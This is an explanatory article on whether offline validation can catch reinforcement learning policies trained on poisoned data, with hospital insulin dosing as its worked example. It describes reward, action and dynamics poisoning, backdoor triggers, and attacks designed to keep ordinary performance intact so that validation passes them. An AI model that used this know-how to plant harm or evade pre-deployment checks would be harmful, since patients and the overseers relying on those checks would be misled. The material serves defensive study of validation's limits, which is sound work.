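# Whether offline validation can reveal a poisoned reinforcement learning policy before deployment

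## What offline validation checks and what poisoned data can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act in a sequence of situations. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. Offline validation is any check of a policy's performance before deployment, with learning turned off. A developer may estimate performance from recorded data, run the policy in a simulator, or test it in the real world under supervision. Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a policy learns. Anyone who trains on data from outside sources has reason to ask whether validation would reveal poisoning before deployment.

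Hospital insulin dosing is a useful running example because researchers have trained controllers on old records and gone on to try them with patients. A controller uses a patient's record to recommend a dose, and the next blood glucose reading shows how well the dose worked. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, and too much can make it dangerously low. None of the insulin studies reports tampering, but they show how these controllers are normally developed and where an attacker could interfere.

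### States, rewards and return

*Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) presents 376,310 dosing decisions from the records of 12,209 intensive-care patients at one American institution. The state for each decision is the information available at the time, which consists of up to 400 recent events in the patient's record, including laboratory results, drug doses and glucose readings. The action is the clinician's choice to keep the insulin infusion at the same rate, change the rate or stop the infusion. The reward is a number that scores the result. Here it is calculated from the next glucose reading, peaking near 112 milligrams per decilitre and turning negative below about 77 or above about 165. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode. The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the data, which here is the clinicians' way of choosing doses.

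The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards discounted. In one version of their experiments Frost and Harris used a discount factor γ of 0.95 per decision, so that a reward ten decisions away counts for about 60% of its face value. The value of a policy π is its expected return, written J(π):

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and E is the average over everything determined by chance. In the definition in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), that includes the episode's starting state, the actions sampled from the policy and the environment's responses. J(π) therefore depends on both the policy and the setting. The same controller may have a high value on a ward of stable patients and a low one on a ward of patients recovering from surgery.

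Many algorithms learn a second function alongside the policy. The critic, or Q-function, estimates the return that follows from taking action a in state s. It should satisfy a recursion:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γQ(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the policy takes there. Training then shifts the policy towards actions with high Q-values. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the critic to a measuring instrument, and points out that a systematically wrong critic is worse than none, since the policy may learn the wrong behaviour efficiently. The recursion also carries an error in one state back to the states that lead there, which is why poisoned records can do harm well away from the situations they describe.

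### From records to deployment

In classic online reinforcement learning, the agent acts, observes the result, updates its policy and acts again. Letting an untrained agent experiment with patients' insulin this way would be too dangerous. Offline training avoids this problem because the agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment. Levine and colleagues suggest that it may be the only viable option in health care.

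*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a practical five-stage pipeline. Developers collect or curate a dataset, train candidate policies on it, evaluate them in simulation or from logs, deploy one with limited authority or behind a safety layer, and fine-tune it online under strict monitoring. An insulin project in Shanghai followed the first four stages closely. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on the records of 12,981 inpatients, combining imitation of clinicians with reward maximization. They compared its doses with those of physicians on past cases and had endocrinologists judge its advice at the bedside. They then used it to treat 16 patients for five days, with physicians deciding whether to accept each recommendation.

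Validating a reinforcement learning policy offline is harder than validating most machine learning models. A developer can test an image classifier on held-out pictures whose labels are known, but hospital records contain no such labels for a dosing policy. They show what happened after the dose the clinician gave, not what would have happened after a different one. A policy that improves on the clinicians must sometimes choose different doses, so developers most need data on the choices that the records cover least. How useful the records are for validation depends on coverage, the degree to which they contain the states the evaluated policy would reach and the actions it would take.

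If a developer freezes the policy after validation, the deployed policy is the same one that passed. Online fine-tuning resumes learning, this time from the agent's own actions, so from the first update onwards the validation result applies to an earlier version of the policy, not the one in use.

### Three checks under one name

"Offline validation" can mean estimating a policy's performance from logged data, running the policy in a simulator, or testing it in a real trial with learning switched off. These checks use different inputs, and poison reaches them in different ways.

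Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value from data that another policy produced. Frost and Harris describe it as the de facto standard for judging safety and efficacy in clinical reinforcement learning, where prospective trials are scarce. Their method fits a fresh critic to each candidate policy to predict the return from the start of an episode. Wang and colleagues instead used importance weights, which give a recorded trajectory more influence if the candidate policy would have been more likely to produce it. Both methods need recorded states, actions and rewards with adequate coverage. Importance weighting also needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which analysts often have to estimate from the same log. An attacker who can edit the log can therefore change almost every input. Holding some data back does not solve this. *Insulin4RL* reserves a tenth of its patients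 for validation and another tenth for testing, which guards against overfitting, but if someone had altered the records before the split, every part could contain the changes.

A simulator check needs a model of how the environment responds, a reward function and a set of starting states. Whether poisoned data can affect the check depends largely on where the model came from. Diabetes researchers often use the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted. According to *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it combines mathematical models of glucose regulation, meal absorption, insulin absorption, the glucose sensor and the pump, and includes a set of virtual patients. Poisoned records in a hospital's treatment log cannot change this simulator's equations, because somebody else wrote them beforehand. The developer still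 chooses which cases to run, and may choose only a few. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), a study of a dosing controller that adapts to users' preferences, relied on three virtual patients (one adult, one adolescent and one child).

Other simulators are learned from the training data. Wang and colleagues trained a "patient model" on historical records to predict how glucose responds to treatment, then trained the policy by having it interact with that model. The model's glucose predictions were off by 2.1 to 2.3 millimoles per litre on average, while the target range was only 6.1 millimoles per litre wide. An honest developer can measure this ordinary model error on independent patients. Poisoned data would add a worse problem, because the same altered records would shape both the policy and the simulator used to test it. If those records made a harmful dose look harmless, the policy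 could learn to give that dose and the simulator could show the patient doing well.

Real trial runs need access to the environment, a way to limit harm, trustworthy measurements and enough episodes to tell a good policy from a bad one. They count as offline validation so long as the policy does not learn from them. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomised 149 adults at three Chinese hospitals to insulin doses from either senior physicians or a system developed from the earlier Shanghai work. Over five days, patients dosed by the system spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, against 73.6% for those dosed by physicians, which met the preset standard for the system being no worse. The glucose readings came from sensors on the patients, so nothing in the old records could have altered them.

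Such a trial can go wrong in other ways, through its instruments, supervision or choice of cases. Physicians reviewed the system's recommendations and adopted 752 of 760, so the trial measured the policy and its reviewers together. It also excluded people who were pregnant, had severe kidney disease or infections, or underwent surgery during their stay, so its favourable result doesn't show how the system would dose them.

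### What poison alters, and who can alter it

Most training records are transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Poisoning can change any of these. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a paper on attacks against training from human preferences, sorts earlier attacks on reinforcement learning by whether they manipulate rewards, actions or the environment's dynamics, which determine the state that follows each action. In an insulin log, a false reward could make a dangerous glucose level look desirable, and a false action could attribute the effect of one dose to another. Training data can also contain false observations. Showing a false reading to a finished policy is an attack at decision time. Backdoor attacks combine both methods, using poisoned training data to create a harmful response and an input pattern called a trigger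 to activate it later.

When the tampering happens also matters. In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) distinguish transition-level poisoning, where someone edits records after collection, from trajectory-level poisoning, where someone interferes during collection. Their definitions allow an attacker to add or delete data as well as alter it. Editing a stored glucose value changes that record and leaves the rest of the patient's history as it was. Tampering with the meter at the bedside may lead a nurse to give a different dose, which changes what actually happens to the patient for the rest of the episode.

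"5% poisoned" is ambiguous because it can refer to transitions or trajectories. *Insulin4RL* contains 13,652 episodes with about 28 decisions each. Changing one decision in every episode would alter under 4% of the transitions but affect 100% of the trajectories.

A small fraction of poisoned data can also do more harm than its size suggests. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved that when an adversary may replace a fraction ε of the transitions, no learning algorithm can guarantee a loss of return smaller than the order of d·H·ε, where H is the length of an episode and d is the number of features needed to describe states and actions. The bound holds even if the adversary changes only rewards. This worst-case theorem covers a simplified class of problems and does not predict the damage in any particular hospital. The reason for it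 is quite general, though. A dataset contains few examples of a rare situation, so poison that is a negligible share of the whole dataset can outweigh the clean data about that situation.

*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the attacker provides or processes the data, because offline training encourages anyone to share experience and developers to reuse it. *CS-GBA* (2026), a paper on backdoors, assumes an attacker who can read the whole dataset and modify states, actions and rewards in up to about 5% of it, but cannot change the training code or the environment. Both assumptions are plausible for medical data. The records behind *Insulin4RL* passed from a hospital into a public database called MIMIC-IV, and then to researchers who merged overlapping infusions, removed outliers and labelled the decisions.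 A dishonest party at any of these stages could make harmful changes that look like legitimate processing.

Attacks also have different goals. The attack in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage* is meant only to minimise return. *CS-GBA* is designed to keep ordinary performance close to that of a clean policy, to avoid suspicion before the trigger appears. The poison in *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL* (Yu, Kang and Zhang, 2024) leaves performance intact during offline training but causes a significant drop once online fine-tuning starts.

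### Compromised policies and false passes

A policy is compromised if poisoned training data makes its present or later behaviour worse, or causes it to serve an attacker. It may still perform acceptably on average, and it may not have misbehaved yet. A false pass is a validation result that approves a compromised policy.

In the simplest arrangement the developer computes an estimate Ĵ(π) of the policy's value and approves the policy if the estimate reaches some threshold. Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, start from this rule and note that an attacker can exploit it in both directions, getting a bad policy approved or a good one rejected. A wrong estimate is only one way to a false pass, however. Write J_test for the policy's true value under the conditions of the test and J_deploy for its value in use. Then

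J_deploy = Ĵ + (J_test − Ĵ) + (J_deploy − J_test)

The first bracket is the measurement error, and the second is the difference between the test and deployment. Either can hide harm, and some harm does not show in J at all. The three questions below organise the evidence on what validation can reveal.

A poisoned policy can do harm without lowering return. A controller that favoured one manufacturer's insulin could serve an attacker and keep glucose in range just as well, so a reward based on glucose would be unchanged. Rare harm does lower return, but by very little. If a policy drove one patient in 1,000 out of range for an entire five-day stay, average time in range would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. That is too small to detect in a trial like the randomised one by Ying and colleagues, where the confidence interval was almost 11 points wide. A group of 75 patients, the number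 who received the system's doses in that trial, would include no such case about 93% of the time.

J_test does not reflect harm that occurs only outside the tested conditions, such as when a trigger is present, when the policy treats a kind of patient the trial excluded, or after online learning starts. Measuring J_test more carefully does not reveal this harm.

A validation report may not show whether its measurement can be trusted, because a reading from a patient's own sensor and an estimate from a log that strangers have handled may both appear as a single number. If the attacker altered the log, the estimate Ĵ may stay above the threshold even when the harm is large, frequent and present in every test.

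## Estimating a policy's value from logged data

Even when every state, action and reward in the log is genuine, off-policy evaluation gives only an estimate Ĵ(π) of a new policy's value, and that estimate can be badly wrong. The error limits how small a loss a developer can detect. If estimates are routinely 20% off, a policy that loses 5% of the return will not stand out. The error depends on the estimator, how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the log, and how many decisions an episode contains.

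### Reweighting recorded episodes

Importance sampling keeps the returns that the behaviour policy earned and changes how much each one counts. For each decision in a recorded trajectory, the analyst divides the probability that the new policy π would take the recorded action by the probability that the behaviour policy, written β, had of taking it. The product of these ratios is the trajectory's weight w, and the estimate is the average of weight times return:

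w = [π(a₀|s₀) / β(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁) / β(a₁|s₁)] × …

Ĵ_IS = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ

Here n is the number of trajectories and Gᵢ is the return of trajectory i. The method needs no model of how patients respond to insulin, because their responses affect a trajectory's probability in the same way under both policies and so cancel in the ratio. Xie, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* that the estimate is unbiased as long as β could have produced every trajectory that π could produce. Unbiased means that the errors would average out to zero over many logs, but the error from a hospital's single log may still be enormous because the weights are products.

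If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each logged action, a 100-step trajectory has a weight of 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million. Over 28 decisions, the average length of an *Insulin4RL* episode, the weight would be about 165. A ratio of 1.2 is also modest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests estimators on a simulated home-visiting programme. The old policy visits families at the second-highest level of need 50% of the time, and the new one visits them 90% of the time. The ratio for each such visit is 1.8, so four visits multiply the weight by more than 10.

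The estimate is unstable because trajectories typical of the new policy are rare in the log. For example, the old policy might choose between two actions by tossing a fair coin, while the new one picks the first action 60% of the time. Over 100 steps, the new policy picks the first action at least 60 times in more than half of its episodes, but the old policy does so in fewer than 3%. An analyst would have to judge more than half of the new policy's episodes from less than 3% of the log.

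A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², which equals n when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 as a single trajectory dominates. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, evaluated policies on 500 held-out patient trajectories. Their main policy had an effective sample size of 1.9, with one trajectory carrying two-thirds of the total weight, even after they capped the ratio at each step at 20, which affected 47% of the ratios. Capping limits extreme weights but adds bias, because the capped weights no longer correspond to the policy under test.

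The effective sample size can also be small when episodes are short. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated policies for choosing clot-preventing drugs after a stroke, using the records of 44,894 Korean patients. Each episode had only two decisions, yet the effective sample size was 0.21% of the cohort, or about 94 patients. Doctors had chosen the most common treatment about 35 times as often as the rarest, so there were few records for evaluating a policy that preferred uncommon treatments.

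Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of trajectories:

Ĵ_WIS = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The result always lies between the lowest and highest recorded returns, which rules out absurd values and usually reduces the variance, but the estimate is biased in small samples. If one trajectory has nearly all the weight, Ĵ_WIS is roughly that one patient's return, however many patients are in the log. When Lee et al. tested another sepsis policy, a single trajectory had 499.9 of the 500 units of weight.

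Analysts can reduce the variance further by discarding irrelevant detail. Per-decision importance sampling, one of the methods that Lobo and colleagues describe, weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point, since later actions cannot affect an earlier reward. Xie and colleagues merge histories that leave the patient in an equivalent situation and compare how often each policy reaches it. This helps most when many histories lead to the same situation, but the analyst has to know which ones are equivalent, and hardly any two match exactly in patient records as detailed as those in *Insulin4RL*.

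### Fitting a critic to the policy under test

Fitted Q evaluation avoids products of ratios altogether. The analyst trains a new critic for the policy under test, starting with a rough Q-function and computing a target for every recorded transition:

y = r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that π would take in s′

The analyst then fits a new Q-function that minimises the average of (Q(s, a) − y)², recomputes the targets with it, and repeats until the values settle. The estimate is the average Q-value at the start of an episode:

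Ĵ_FQE = (1/n) Σ Q(s₀, π(s₀))

If π chooses at random, the analyst averages over its possible actions. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses the method for robots partly because it does not require the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which robot datasets rarely include.

Its main source of error is the fitted function. The action a comes from the log, but a′ comes from the new policy and may never appear in the log. A neural network still estimates the value of a′ by extrapolating from other data, and the recursion then spreads any error to other estimates.

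An estimate of a policy's value read directly from the critic that trained it tends to be too high, because training favours actions to which the critic gives high values, including values that are high by mistake. Across about 450 training runs on the stroke records, Rhee found that these estimates were between 5 and 131 times as large as those from fitted Q evaluation.

Checking a fitted critic is harder than checking an ordinary prediction. An obvious test is to measure how well Q(s, a) matches r + γQ(s′, a′) on held-out transitions. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain why the squared difference can mislead. On average it equals

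(error in satisfying the recursion)² + (variance of the target)

The variance comes from chance in the patient's response, but its size depends on the critic. A wrong critic that assigns similar values to all outcomes can therefore score better than the correct one. Separating the two terms directly would require two independent outcomes of the same action in the same state, but a patient receives each dose only once.

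Van der Laan and colleagues offer a way around this. If a critic is correct, its signed errors average to zero under any weighting of the states and actions. Their method compares several candidate critics, uses the difference between each pair as a weighting, and picks the candidate with the smallest worst-case average error after a penalty. It can find the best critic in the set, but even that critic may be inaccurate. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem. Developers use evaluation methods to tune their training algorithms, but the evaluation methods also have settings that need tuning.

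### Combining weights and a critic

The doubly robust estimator starts with the critic's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it:

Ĵ_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ { V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ w₀:ₜ [ rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ] }

V(s) is the critic's average value for the actions π would take in state s, and w₀:ₜ is the product of the ratios up to step t. The square bracket measures how far the recorded outcome differed from the critic's prediction. If the critic is right, these differences average to zero, so errors in the weights don't bias the estimate. If the action probabilities are right, the weighted differences remove the critic's bias, provided the analyst fitted the critic on separate data.

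In practice both are usually somewhat wrong, and large weights multiply the critic's errors. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) compared seven estimators on simulated control tasks by rank correlation, where 1 means the right order and −1 the reverse. The doubly robust estimator ranked ten policies for a hopping robot fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69. For a running robot, its correlation was −0.48, worse than importance sampling or fitted Q evaluation alone.

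### Actions that the log does not contain

These methods all require the log to cover the actions the new policy would take. Suppose that clinicians never gave more than 10 units of insulin an hour to a certain kind of patient, and the new policy would give 20. Two hospitals could have statistically identical logs even if 20 units would be harmless in one and fatal in the other. An analyst with only the log cannot tell which case applies, so they must assume something about the effect of the higher dose. It is reasonable to assume that 10.5 units works much like 10, but much less reasonable to assume that 20 does.

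The estimators handle the missing action differently, and none of them reveals the problem by itself. Episodes with the twenty-unit dose never appear in the log, so they add nothing to the importance sampling total. The weights therefore average less than 1 over many logs, but they are too noisy for this to be a useful warning. Weighted importance sampling rescales the weights, which removes even that sign, and estimates the policy's value as if the policy never gave the large dose. Fitted Q evaluation extrapolates, so its estimate depends on the network's architecture as well as the data. A policy that poisoning has pushed towards unusual actions would therefore be especially hard to value, even from an untampered log.

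Theorists often measure coverage with a constant C, the largest ratio of how often a policy would reach a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) compares what different methods require. Importance sampling requires coverage of the actions. Fitted Q evaluation requires data on the states and actions that each candidate policy would reach. Choosing the policy whose critic most closely satisfies the recursion is more demanding, because the data must also cover an optimal policy and at least one candidate critic must be nearly optimal.

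Even with good coverage, the comparison between policies can be unfair. In Rhee's stroke study, fitted Q evaluation suggested that a learned policy outperformed the physicians by 0.0101 on the reward scale (p = 0.0002). Rhee then subtracted the part of the reward that a separate model could predict from patients' condition before treatment. The gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. Sicker patients had probably received more intensive treatment and also had worse outcomes, so the original reward partly measured how ill they were to begin with. Anyone relying on the first result could have approved the policy for a benefit that probably didn't exist, even though no attacker was involved.

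### Why long episodes are so difficult

The amount of logged data needed to estimate a policy's value can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved this for a setting that looks favourable, where every policy's Q-function is a weighted sum of d known features and the data cover all d features as evenly as possible. Ordinary regression would work well there for a single decision, but for H decisions any method needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples or more to estimate the value to within a fixed error. With 20 features and 10 decisions, that is 10 billion samples, ignoring constant factors.

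The proof uses an environment with d/2 ordinary states at each step and one special state. The data cover every feature but never include the special state. Its features are a combination of the ordinary states' features, and its value is √(d/2) times theirs. An analyst can therefore calculate its value from theirs, but any error grows by the same factor. The policy under test starts in the special state, so the error grows again at every step. As a result, a difference in the final reward that is too small to detect separates a policy worth 0 from one worth 1.

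The theorem concerns the worst case, and Wang, Foster and Kakade also identify two conditions under which the amount of data needed stays manageable. The first is that the policy under test visits much the same situations as the log, which is more likely to hold for small changes to an existing policy. The second is that the data cover the features well and the features can represent every intermediate calculation in the recursion, not just the final Q-function. This second condition is difficult to confirm from data.

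A developer may only need to know which policy is best, not exactly how good it is. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, selecting the best policy is no easier than estimating a policy's value. Their argument adds an initial choice between a known, fixed payoff and continuing under policy π. A reliable selection method would show which is worth more. By repeating the selection with different payoffs, an analyst could narrow down the value of π, so the selection method could also be used for evaluation. They derive a minimum of roughly A^(H−1)/ε² episodes, where A is the number of actions, H is the number of decisions per episode and ε is the tolerated loss. With three actions and 28 decisions, the numerator alone is about 7.6 trillion.

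Some selection problems are much easier than the one in the proof. For example, if all the candidates are equally good, any choice will do. But deciding whether a new policy beats an old one of known value is very close to the problem in the proof, so a developer cannot count on an approval decision being easy.

### How accurate current estimators are

In the best recent results, Deng and colleagues used fitted Q evaluation with a pretrained vision model to predict how well robot policies would perform. The average error in the estimated return was between 2.3% and 5.6% on four sets of simulated manipulation tasks, and 7.5% on a real robot arm stacking blocks. They also tested three video world models, which are learned simulators that generate the images a robot would see. All three had errors above 50% on the longest simulated tasks, because mistakes in early frames affected all the later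 ones.

The four sets of simulated tasks were a favourable test because coverage was probably good. Deng and colleagues trained the policies to imitate demonstrations from the same benchmark that supplied much of the log. On a different benchmark, where a robot had to complete up to five tasks in a row, their method estimated that a policy would finish 3.61 tasks on average, but the true figure was 4.32. The estimates were worse for tasks later in the sequence, where the log contained fewer examples.

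A method can also rank policies well but get their values wrong. On one set of tasks, a world model's estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with the true returns, but their average error was 8%, more than three times that of fitted Q evaluation. If policies are approved when their estimated value passes a threshold, an estimator that overrates every policy by the same amount would rank them perfectly but still lead to the approval of some that should fail.

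Results on standard control tasks vary more. In the comparison by Goli and colleagues, the rank correlation for fitted Q evaluation ranged from 0.89 on balancing a pendulum to −0.03 on the running robot. Their own method, which joins short generated trajectories into long ones, had correlations between 0.63 and 0.96. Every method became less accurate as episodes grew longer. On the hopping robot, importance sampling had the second-lowest error of six methods at 128 steps and the second-highest at 1,000.

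Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues got worse results on two Atari games. They trained candidate policies on half of a dataset of a million transitions and used the other half to choose between them. Neither fitted Q evaluation nor their own method consistently did better than picking a policy at random. The dataset is a standard benchmark that was not designed to be difficult, but it was not collected to cover the candidate policies either. A developer cannot assume that an estimator with a 5% error on one problem will be nearly as accurate on another.

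### Approving only with a margin of safety

One response to all this uncertainty is to build it into the approval rule. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed algorithms that keep the probability of a harmful result below a limit δ set by the user. They called them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe the safety test that several such algorithms use. It computes the weighted returns wᵢGᵢ, takes their mean and subtracts a margin:

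L = mean − b·√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The new policy passes the test only if L is at least as high as the old policy's value. Returns are scaled to between 0 and 1, and b is the largest possible weighted return. If the trajectories are independent and coverage is adequate, a policy worse than the old one passes with probability at most δ.

The margin grows in proportion to b, so long episodes are a problem here too. With δ at 5%, shrinking the margin to 0.05 takes about 600 episodes if b is 1, and about 60,000 if b is 10. For 28 decisions with a maximum ratio of 1.2 at each, b is about 165 and the same margin takes about 16 million episodes, while *Insulin4RL* has 13,652. Weighted importance sampling usually gives steadier estimates, but it divides by the total weight, which makes the terms depend on one another, so the guarantee no longer holds. Ozisik and Thomas note that practitioners are still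 more likely to use it because it needs less data.

The guarantee also covers only one policy, chosen without looking at the test data. If a developer tested 20 harmful policies on separate logs, and each policy had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Dividing δ by the number of candidates keeps the overall chance of approving a harmful policy at or below δ. With 20 candidates, this doubles the number of episodes needed for the same margin.

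The test works best with short episodes and modest changes to the policy. Thomas and colleagues tried their approach in a detailed simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a policy set the insulin dose before meals and each episode lasted one day. They required that the new policy not increase dangerously low blood sugar. In 200 simulated trials, their algorithm never returned a policy that broke this requirement, and it could improve on the original treatment with three to six months of data. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar.

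A developer can use the same test for any harm that can be scored from a recorded episode, without relying on the training reward. However, the limit δ covers only the average of that score under the conditions in the log. It also assumes that the old policy produced the logged trajectories, and an attacker who can edit the log could make that assumption false. Failing the test is weak evidence against a policy, since a good policy will also fail when there is too little data.

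## Poison that lowers ordinary performance

Validation works best against poison that makes a policy worse in ordinary conditions. To catch it, a developer needs a test environment that the attacker could not alter and a trustworthy figure for how well an unpoisoned policy performs there. Running the policy in a simulator or a trial avoids the error that comes from estimating its performance from logged data. Returns still vary by chance from one episode to the next, so the developer has to decide how large a shortfall counts as evidence of harm.

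### Validation as a hypothesis test

The comparison can be a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the suspect policy is at least as good as a clean one, which has value J₀. The developer runs the suspect policy for n episodes and rejects it if its average return falls below a cut-off. A false alarm means rejecting a clean policy, and a miss, or false pass, means approving a compromised one. Raising the cut-off reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and only running more episodes can reduce both.

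Suppose that a clean policy has a known average return of 3,000, that single episodes have a standard deviation of 600, and that poisoning has cost the suspect policy 5% of its return, or 150. The number of episodes needed is

n = [(z_α + z_β) · σ / Δ]²

where σ is the standard deviation, Δ is the drop to be detected, and z_α and z_β depend on the error rates the developer will accept. Allowing 5% false alarms gives z_α = 1.645, and catching 90% of such policies gives z_β = 1.282. The answer is 138 episodes, with a cut-off of about 2,916. If the developer must also measure the clean policy's average, both figures contain noise and the test takes 275 episodes per policy.

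The number of episodes needed to detect a drop in performance varies inversely with the square of the drop, so small drops take far more episodes to find than large ones. The last column of the table covers a separate problem, variation between training runs, and is calculated as if the developer could run unlimited episodes.

| Drop in return | Episodes if the clean mean is known | Episodes per policy if it must be measured | Chance of detection if clean training runs vary by 200 |
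|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (30) | 3,426 | 6,852 | 7% |
| 5% (150) | 138 | 275 | 19% |
| 10% (300) | 35 | 69 | 44% |
| 20% (600) | 9 | 18 | 91% |

Passing a short test is weak evidence that a policy is sound. With 10 episodes and the same 5% false-alarm rate, a policy that is 150 worse than the reference would pass about 80% of the time. The developer can instead reverse the burden of proof and approve a policy only if the data show that it is less than 150 worse than the reference. With the same 138 episodes, the developer would then have a 5% chance of approving a policy that is 150 worse and a 10% chance of rejecting one that is as good as the reference. Seldonian algorithms and the randomised insulin trial both put the burden of proof on the new policy.

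In a simulator, developers can also reduce the number of episodes they need by running both policies from the same starting states and analysing the difference between each pair of returns. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends using the standard deviation of those differences to plan a paired comparison. If the paired returns had a correlation of 0.75, the example would need 69 pairs of episodes instead of 275 episodes per policy.

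### Variation between training runs

The clean policy in the example is one of many that the same algorithm and data could produce, because the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples depend on a random seed. If the values of clean policies are normally distributed with a mean of 3,000 and a standard deviation of 200, then 23% of them are at least 150 below average. A developer could run a suspect policy for a million episodes, establish that its value is 2,850, and still not know whether poison or an unlucky seed lowered it.

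Running more episodes hardly helps. With 138 episodes, the variance of the measured average is 200² + 600²/138, and more episodes would reduce only the second term, which is about 6% of the total. A developer who ignored seed variation and kept the cut-off at 2,916 would reject 34% of clean policies instead of 5%. Lowering the cut-off enough to restore the 5% rate would leave an 18% chance of catching a policy from a run in which poisoning lowers performance by 150 on average. Unlimited episodes would raise that chance only to 19%.

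Seed variation matters less if the developer only requires a minimum level of performance. If a policy must score 2,900 to be useful, enough episodes will show that one that averages 2,850 fails, whatever the cause. Seed variation makes it harder to infer from the score that someone tampered with the data, and the developer has to retrain to do so. In the example, about 16 training runs on the suspect data would reveal an average drop of 150 in the score if the clean average were known. If it were unknown, the developer would need about 31 runs on each of the suspect and clean datasets.

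A standard deviation of 200 is also optimistic for some tasks. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, trained an online algorithm on a simulated running robot and got an average return of 3,690 across 10 seeds, with a standard deviation of 1,086. With that much variation, detecting a 5% loss would take almost 600 training runs on each dataset. They also compared two groups of five runs and found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031), although both used the same algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reported a more extreme case on the same type of robot, where two groups of five identically configured runs differed with p = 0.0016.

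Researchers who use only a few runs can also underestimate how much results vary. Colas and colleagues show that a plausible underestimate from five pilot runs could lead a researcher to plan for 7 runs when 17 were needed. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, while *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests about 10. Average scores from small samples are also imprecise. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for online algorithms with safety constraints, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average score with three seeds and 22% with five.

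Offline training adds its own instability. Fujimoto and Gu (2021) found in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* that policies trained offline could do well on average but still perform badly in some of their 10 test episodes. Performance also changed considerably between nearby stopping points late in training. The online comparison algorithm was much steadier in both respects. A clean reference for an offline policy should therefore include the spread between episodes, seeds and stopping points as well as an average.

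### How much performance poison costs

Most attacks in the research literature reduce performance by much more than 5%. These results come from simulated tasks, mainly robots that hop, walk or run. The researchers measured each policy in an unpoisoned environment, a clean reference that a real developer may lack.

In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) changed only the rewards in the training data. Their attacker could read the whole dataset but did not know which algorithm the developer would use. The total change was limited to the amount needed to reverse the sign of 30% of the rewards. They tested six combinations of dataset and algorithm, scoring a random policy at about 0 and an expert at about 100. The smallest drop in score was 11%, for a walking robot trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL), an algorithm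 that gives low values to actions the data do not support. The largest was 64%, from 85.2 to 30.3, for a hopping robot also trained with CQL. Every drop was at least five times the reported spread between clean runs, so a developer with clean runs to compare against would probably have noticed it.

Reversing 30% of the rewards at random did much less harm. It lowered the score by less than 6% on five of the six combinations, although it cut the hopping robot's score by 71%. Random errors are a poor guide to what a deliberate attacker could do, and one attack isn't a reliable guide to another. On a running robot, the main attack lowered the score from 44.3 to 37.8, but an older method with the same budget lowered it to 1.7.

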